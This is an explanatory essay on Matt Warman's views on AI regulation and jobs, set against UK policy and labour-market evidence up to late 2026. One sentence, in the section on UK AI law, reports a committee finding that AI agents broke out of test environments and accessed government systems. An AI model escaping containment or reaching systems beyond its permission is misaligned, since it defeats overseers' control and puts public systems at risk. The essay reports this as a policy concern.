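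He considered all this less serious than the risk of not using AI. He said the greatest threat to progress in public services was people deciding not to embrace the technology, and he wanted every teacher and lawyer to use it "to the maximum safe extent". He argued that students will hand in more fake essays if they know their teachers do not use AI. That is a fair point about cheating, because people who know the tools are harder to fool, but it does not apply to the Dutch families, who suffered because officials had used AI.

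Warman did not discuss the risk of people losing control of advanced AI, or of it causing human extinction, in this speech or in an article he wrote the following April. The closest he came was the drone story, which he told as an example of a falsehood. A month before the debate, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Clark told the Commons that there had been talk of AI killing many people within a couple of years, and asked for "cool, analytical heads". Davies-Jones spoke of risks "from the immediate to the existential". Warman built his proposals around people misusing AI, though his silence on the larger danger does not show that he dismissed it. By July 2026, more than 125 British lawmakers were backing a campaign to have superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans) recognised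 as a threat to national and global security, according to Fortune (2026).

### Bletchley and national security

In the debate, Warman said he hoped the summit would build "a silicon bridge" to the most important technology of the century. The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that covered both the deliberate misuse of AI and the loss of control over it. Two weeks later, Warman co-chaired a meeting in Parliament on what should follow the summit, with speakers including the former technology secretary Chloe Smith, according to the Institute for the Future of Work's *APPG on the Future of Work* (2023).

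His April 2024 article, published while he was still an MP, is mostly about national security. Warman described technology as the front line of a series of cold wars surrounding the fighting in Ukraine and Gaza, and thought that only governments could provide cyber security on the scale required. He wanted Britain to stay strong in AI development and be "more sceptical" of those who want to buy or invest in firms with influential technology. The government's "small garden, high fence" policy was to block a small number of harmful deals and leave the rest alone. Warman predicted that it would end up blocking more. He thought protectionism harmed innovation but might to some extent help national security, and he still regarded openness as a strength.

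This position is more interventionist than the one he took in the Commons, but it concerns who owns AI companies, not what their systems may do. He said little about safety and proposed no treaty, standard or institution. He called the summit the first and "in some senses so far only" global attempt to deal with the opportunities and risks together. He wanted the talks to move fast enough to matter without diminishing the good that technology can do.

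### UK AI law in late 2026

Britain still has no general AI law. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, told a committee of MPs in late 2023 that she did not expect a bill in that session, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Labour took office in July 2024 and promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. In the June 2026 Lords debate, Lord Watson, a Labour peer, complained that these rules had not appeared, and another peer noted that the latest King's Speech, which lists the government's planned bills, had not mentioned one on AI.

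Ministers therefore still rely mostly on existing regulators and existing law to regulate AI, as Warman wanted, and have acted against particular abuses, as happened with upskirting. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, took credit for banning the use of AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent.

The government has given the subject more prominence since Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. He put Narayan in the cabinet as its first minister for AI and announced that he would dissolve the technology department, as Akin's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026) reported. In his October speech, Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" but would not "look to law alone". That month the government proposed an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI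 companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described the government as still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

MPs have been more definite. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in the UK's AI safety arrangements. The state has no statutory right to access new models and no power to halt their deployment, and companies do not have to report incidents. The AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 to test advanced models, relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. The committee noted that AI agents had already broken out of test environments and accessed government systems.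 It recommended a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, new digital rights and an international convention. Most of the gaps concern how companies build, test and release powerful models, which Warman's proposals barely addressed.

Ministers have not accepted the case for a national law. In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

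## What did he expect AI to do to jobs?

Warman expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed, after a difficult transition that would hit some places harder than others. He set out part of this view in 2022, at the end of the Future of Work Review, and argued for it more fully in the Commons in 2023. By 2025 he doubted that anyone could forecast the outcome.

### The unfinished review

Warman was given the review as a consolation prize after his dismissal in 2021. The chief whip asked whether there was anything he would like, and he asked for something useful to do. Warman told the story in *The Future of Work review that never was*, an article for The House, a magazine about Parliament. Ground News (2025) dates the article to 19 February 2025. A senior adviser told him everybody knew the review had been "invented to keep you busy".

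The government published the terms of reference on 12 May 2022, two days after it left a long-awaited employment bill out of the Queen's Speech, as the law firm DLA Piper noted. Warman had until the end of the summer to identify the main questions about the future labour market, assess some of them in detail and make recommendations. Early discussions had focused on technologies such as AI, but he widened the review to cover skills, workers' rights and place because he found the broader subject more interesting and thought it was inseparable from technology. He met union leaders, Treasury economists and researchers on the four-day week, and planned to finish by bringing together people who seldom spoke to each other. Eight weeks after the review began, Johnson announced his resignation and Warman went back to DCMS.

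Warman closed the review with a letter to Johnson, published on 1 September 2022. In it, Warman (2022), in *Future of Work Review*, grouped what people had told him under four headings:

- **AI and automation.** New technology would "largely arrive incrementally", adding to existing jobs and creating new ones. But rapid automation could leave more workers behind in some areas, and the government should explore how to map and support those places.
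- **Skills.** Colleges, employers and local government should work out together what training their area needed and deliver it quickly.
- **Place and flexibility.** Working from home helps carers, disabled people and older workers to stay in employment, though young people benefit from being in a workplace with others.
- **Workers' rights.** Some people in the gig economy still lacked rights because of how companies arranged their taxes. Employers should be open about what work they expect and when.

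He saw the most room for progress in the last two. Ranking AI below them was understandable three months before the release of ChatGPT. His calm about automation also depended on a shortage of workers. Vacancies outnumbered unemployed people for the first time, so he thought it "hugely beneficial" for machines to take on some of the work. By the autumn of 2025 the shortage had ended, and there were more than two unemployed people for every vacancy.

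Warman left the follow-up to officials in five departments. Asked what the government would do about the review, the Cabinet Office replied that those departments were collaborating but named no specific measures, according to Parallel Parliament. In 2023, as a backbencher, Warman became co-chair of the all-party parliamentary group (APPG) on the future of work, an informal group of MPs and peers, and planned to complete the review there, according to the Institute for the Future of Work's *The Future of Work Review to be completed*. That November, the group's *APPG Speaker Briefing* (2023) still listed the review as work for Warman and his co-chair, the Labour peer Jim Knight, to finish that year. The title of Warman's 2025 article suggests that they never finished it.

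### The "hump"

Warman raised the mapping idea with Rishi Sunak at Prime Minister's Questions on 24 May 2023 (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2023). He said firms such as BT expected to lose tens of thousands of jobs to AI, though many would be created too. This overstated BT's plans. The company had said it would cut up to 55,000 jobs by 2030, but expected AI to replace only about 10,000 of them. Warman asked Sunak to agree that the country should "map the jobs and the regions" most affected, to direct training to them. Sunak called the question "an excellent point" and talked about spending on AI skills, but did not promise a map.

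In the debate on AI five weeks later, Warman explained why he thought the country needed one. When the coal mines closed, everyone could see which places would suffer, but with AI the government could not draw "obvious lines on obvious maps". He gave the example of call centres, which were hiring more staff in parts of the country and which AI would improve. He called this a boom for the people working in them and also "a hump that we need to get over", with training focused on certain communities. He did not explain how it could be both, but he probably meant that towns that relied on call centres would lose jobs once software could answer calls.

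Warman was "profoundly optimistic" that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed in the long term, because every previous industrial revolution had done so. He also expected it to remove the dull parts of many jobs, particularly low-paid ones. He saw "no nobility in protecting people from inevitable technological change", and said that such protection had historically made them poorer.

His historical argument is about whole economies over decades, and a call-centre worker in her fifties may still never get one of the new jobs. Even technology that improves a job can harm the person who holds it. Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, told MPs in July 2026 that digital technology had turned bankers into relationship managers, which "may not have been beneficial to the workers originally in that job", according to UK Parliament. Warman accepted that people would need help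 through the transition, but did not say how long it would last or how many people it would affect.

Warman also asked how newcomers would get their first break without holiday cover, after a radio presenter had reportedly uploaded her old shows so that an AI version of her could fill in while she was away. His optimism does not address this problem, because if AI takes over junior work first, total employment could rise while young people struggle to start a career.

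### Darren Jones's reply

Darren Jones, the Labour MP who chaired the Business and Trade Committee, spoke next. He and Warman both thought that nobody could stop the technology, that it would take over routine tasks, and that it would create new jobs, as earlier revolutions had. Both wanted the government to help people through the change. But Warman expected the disruption to pass, whereas Jones thought productivity might rise so much that the economy would need fewer workers.

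Jones was also more concerned about who would receive the gains. If large, mostly American technology companies took over work that people now do, the profits would go to them, while Britain would have fewer taxpayers and more people claiming benefits. He asked whether those companies would pay for the benefits and answered, "Of course not." He wanted workers to share in the gains through higher pay and a shorter working week.

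He thought employers too often imposed technology on their staff, who then feared surveillance or dismissal by an algorithm. He argued that managers would do better to involve staff, because people would then want to use the new tools. Most workers could not give up their jobs to take a course and did not know where to find training, so he wanted them to have a right to free training at work.

Jones's last point was about welfare. Universal credit, the main benefit for working-age people, might just cover a low-paid worker's basic living costs, but it would not come close to covering the mortgages or rent of the lawyers, journalists and managers whom AI would also affect. The largest gap in Warman's plan was that his main remedy for the hump was training, and he did not say what people would live on while they retrained. Jones admitted that he had no easy answers either.

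Jones later served in the cabinet and has continued to make this case since leaving. In September 2026 he warned that tax revenues could fall and welfare costs rise if automation removed jobs faster than new ones appeared, according to International Business Times UK's *Darren Jones Warns AI Job Shock Could 'Crack' UK Economy* (2026). In a lecture that November, *A modern Britain* (2026), Jones named AI, climate change and defence as the three forces shaping Britain's next decade.

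### Second thoughts in 2025

By the time his article appeared in The House, Warman had lost his seat and was advising UKAI. He wrote that it "remains impossible to comprehensively predict the impact of AI on the overall economy", and blamed this partly on departments each looking at their own part of the problem. The Institute for the Future of Work, which had supported his attempt to finish the review, reached a similar conclusion through its own Pissarides Review. In *Building government capacity for the future of work* (2026), it argued that no single department could understand or manage the effects of AI on work.

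Warman's "overwhelming sense" was that the government "hadn't joined the dots of a coming revolution". But in his 2022 letter to Johnson, written when he was a minister again, he had said the government had "a record to be proud of" in all four areas. The contrast supports his argument that people who lead such reviews should be more independent of government than he was. Johnson had chosen him, and he gave up the review when Johnson offered him a job. An independent reviewer could have carried on after Johnson lost office.

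In the article, Warman was still optimistic, but less certain. He repeated that every industrial revolution had created more jobs than it destroyed, and cited the Tony Blair Institute's conclusion that new jobs would more than make up for those lost. But he no longer thought history proved that this would happen with AI, writing that "we don't know what we don't know."

The Tony Blair Institute's work only weakly supports a forecast about jobs. In *The impact of AI on the labour market*, it estimated that "full and effective adoption" of AI could save almost a quarter of private-sector working time. British firms may not adopt AI fully or effectively. Even if they do, they could use the time saved to produce more, shorten the working week or cut staff.

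Warman had also moved a little closer to Jones's view. He wrote that many people feared change at work would be "done to them", and that higher productivity might lead to more rights to time off, as it had once made the weekend possible. But he still worried that well-meant rules would burden business.

### The evidence so far

British data up to mid-2026 show little effect from AI on total employment. *AI Wrongly Blamed for Britain’s Job Losses, Analysis Suggests* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports Bloomberg Economics' finding that vacancies in jobs exposed to AI were already falling before ChatGPT appeared. These vacancies fell further just after its release but have risen since the summer of 2024. Tax records also show more private-sector workers in several vulnerable sectors than before ChatGPT.

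Ministers gave a similar account on 8 July 2026 at a hearing for the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Kanishka Narayan said the data showed "no signs of net job loss" in the UK and no systematic pattern by age, gender or geography. Kate Dearden, the employment rights minister, was more cautious and called the evidence "quite inconclusive", even though ministers have an interest in reassuring people. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) had also found in January that there was not yet enough evidence to answer many of the questions that matter most for policy.

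City AM's *Britain’s most AI-exposed sectors foot biggest tax bill* described early shifts in hiring and in the skills employers want. It also cited a 2025 government survey in which 97% of employers reported at least one gap in AI-related skills. This finding supports a concern Warman had while working on the government's AI strategy. New Statesman's *AI and automation* quotes him as calling the skills shortage "the thing that worried me most".

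None of this confirms his forecast that AI would cause job losses followed by larger gains. The national figures show neither, but they would look much the same if AI had not yet had its main effect. Blair McDougall, the small business minister, told the committee that firms' use of AI was often widespread but "quite shallow". Warman's expectation of gradual change has held up for employment so far, but the AI industry has grown very quickly. Narayan said AI companies needed about 180 days to add $1 billion of revenue in 2023 and now needed less than two days.

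The predicted effects are much larger than the measured ones. City AM cited a government estimate that existing AI could automate between 10% and 30% of jobs. Narayan said the jobs most exposed in theory were well-paid office jobs and jobs held largely by women. Warman had talked mainly about call centres and the dull parts of low-paid work, although he also said that millions of jobs in every sector were at stake.

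The government is now preparing for worse job losses than the data show. *UK draws up contingency plan for 'unprecedented' AI job losses* (Koopman, 2026) reported in September that it was planning for heavy losses as more companies cut staff. A month later, John Healey announced more than £600 million of investment and promised that AI would not "leave workers behind" (Koopman, 2026, *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package*).

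### Did the government make the map?

The government has made part of it. In November 2023, six months after Warman's question to Sunak, the Department for Education published estimates of how exposed each sector and region was to AI. London was the most exposed because it has so many professional jobs, according to Carrier Management (2023). In his letter, Warman worried about places where workers might be left behind, which are not necessarily the most exposed. A Londoner who loses a job in finance has many other employers nearby, unlike a call-centre worker in a small town.

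The Institute for the Future of Work tried to measure how technology was changing different regions with its Disruption Index. Warman helped to publicise the index by co-chairing a session the institute held in Parliament in April 2024. The index was a charitably funded project, not a government one. Ministers have since given the job of studying AI's actual effects to the AI Economics Institute, a government research body. It received another £23 million in the 2026 Budget for work that includes comparing regions, according to UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026).

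Warman wanted a map so that the government could direct training to the places that needed it most, but such targeting has barely begun. The main programme, AI Skills Boost, offers free courses to every adult in the country. At the July 2026 hearing, the Labour MP Dan Aldridge complained that ministers had no way of adapting their support to different communities, such as his constituency of Weston-super-Mare. McDougall pointed to what he called "an experiment" in Barnsley, where the government was combining public and private support to try out the idea of a "tech town".
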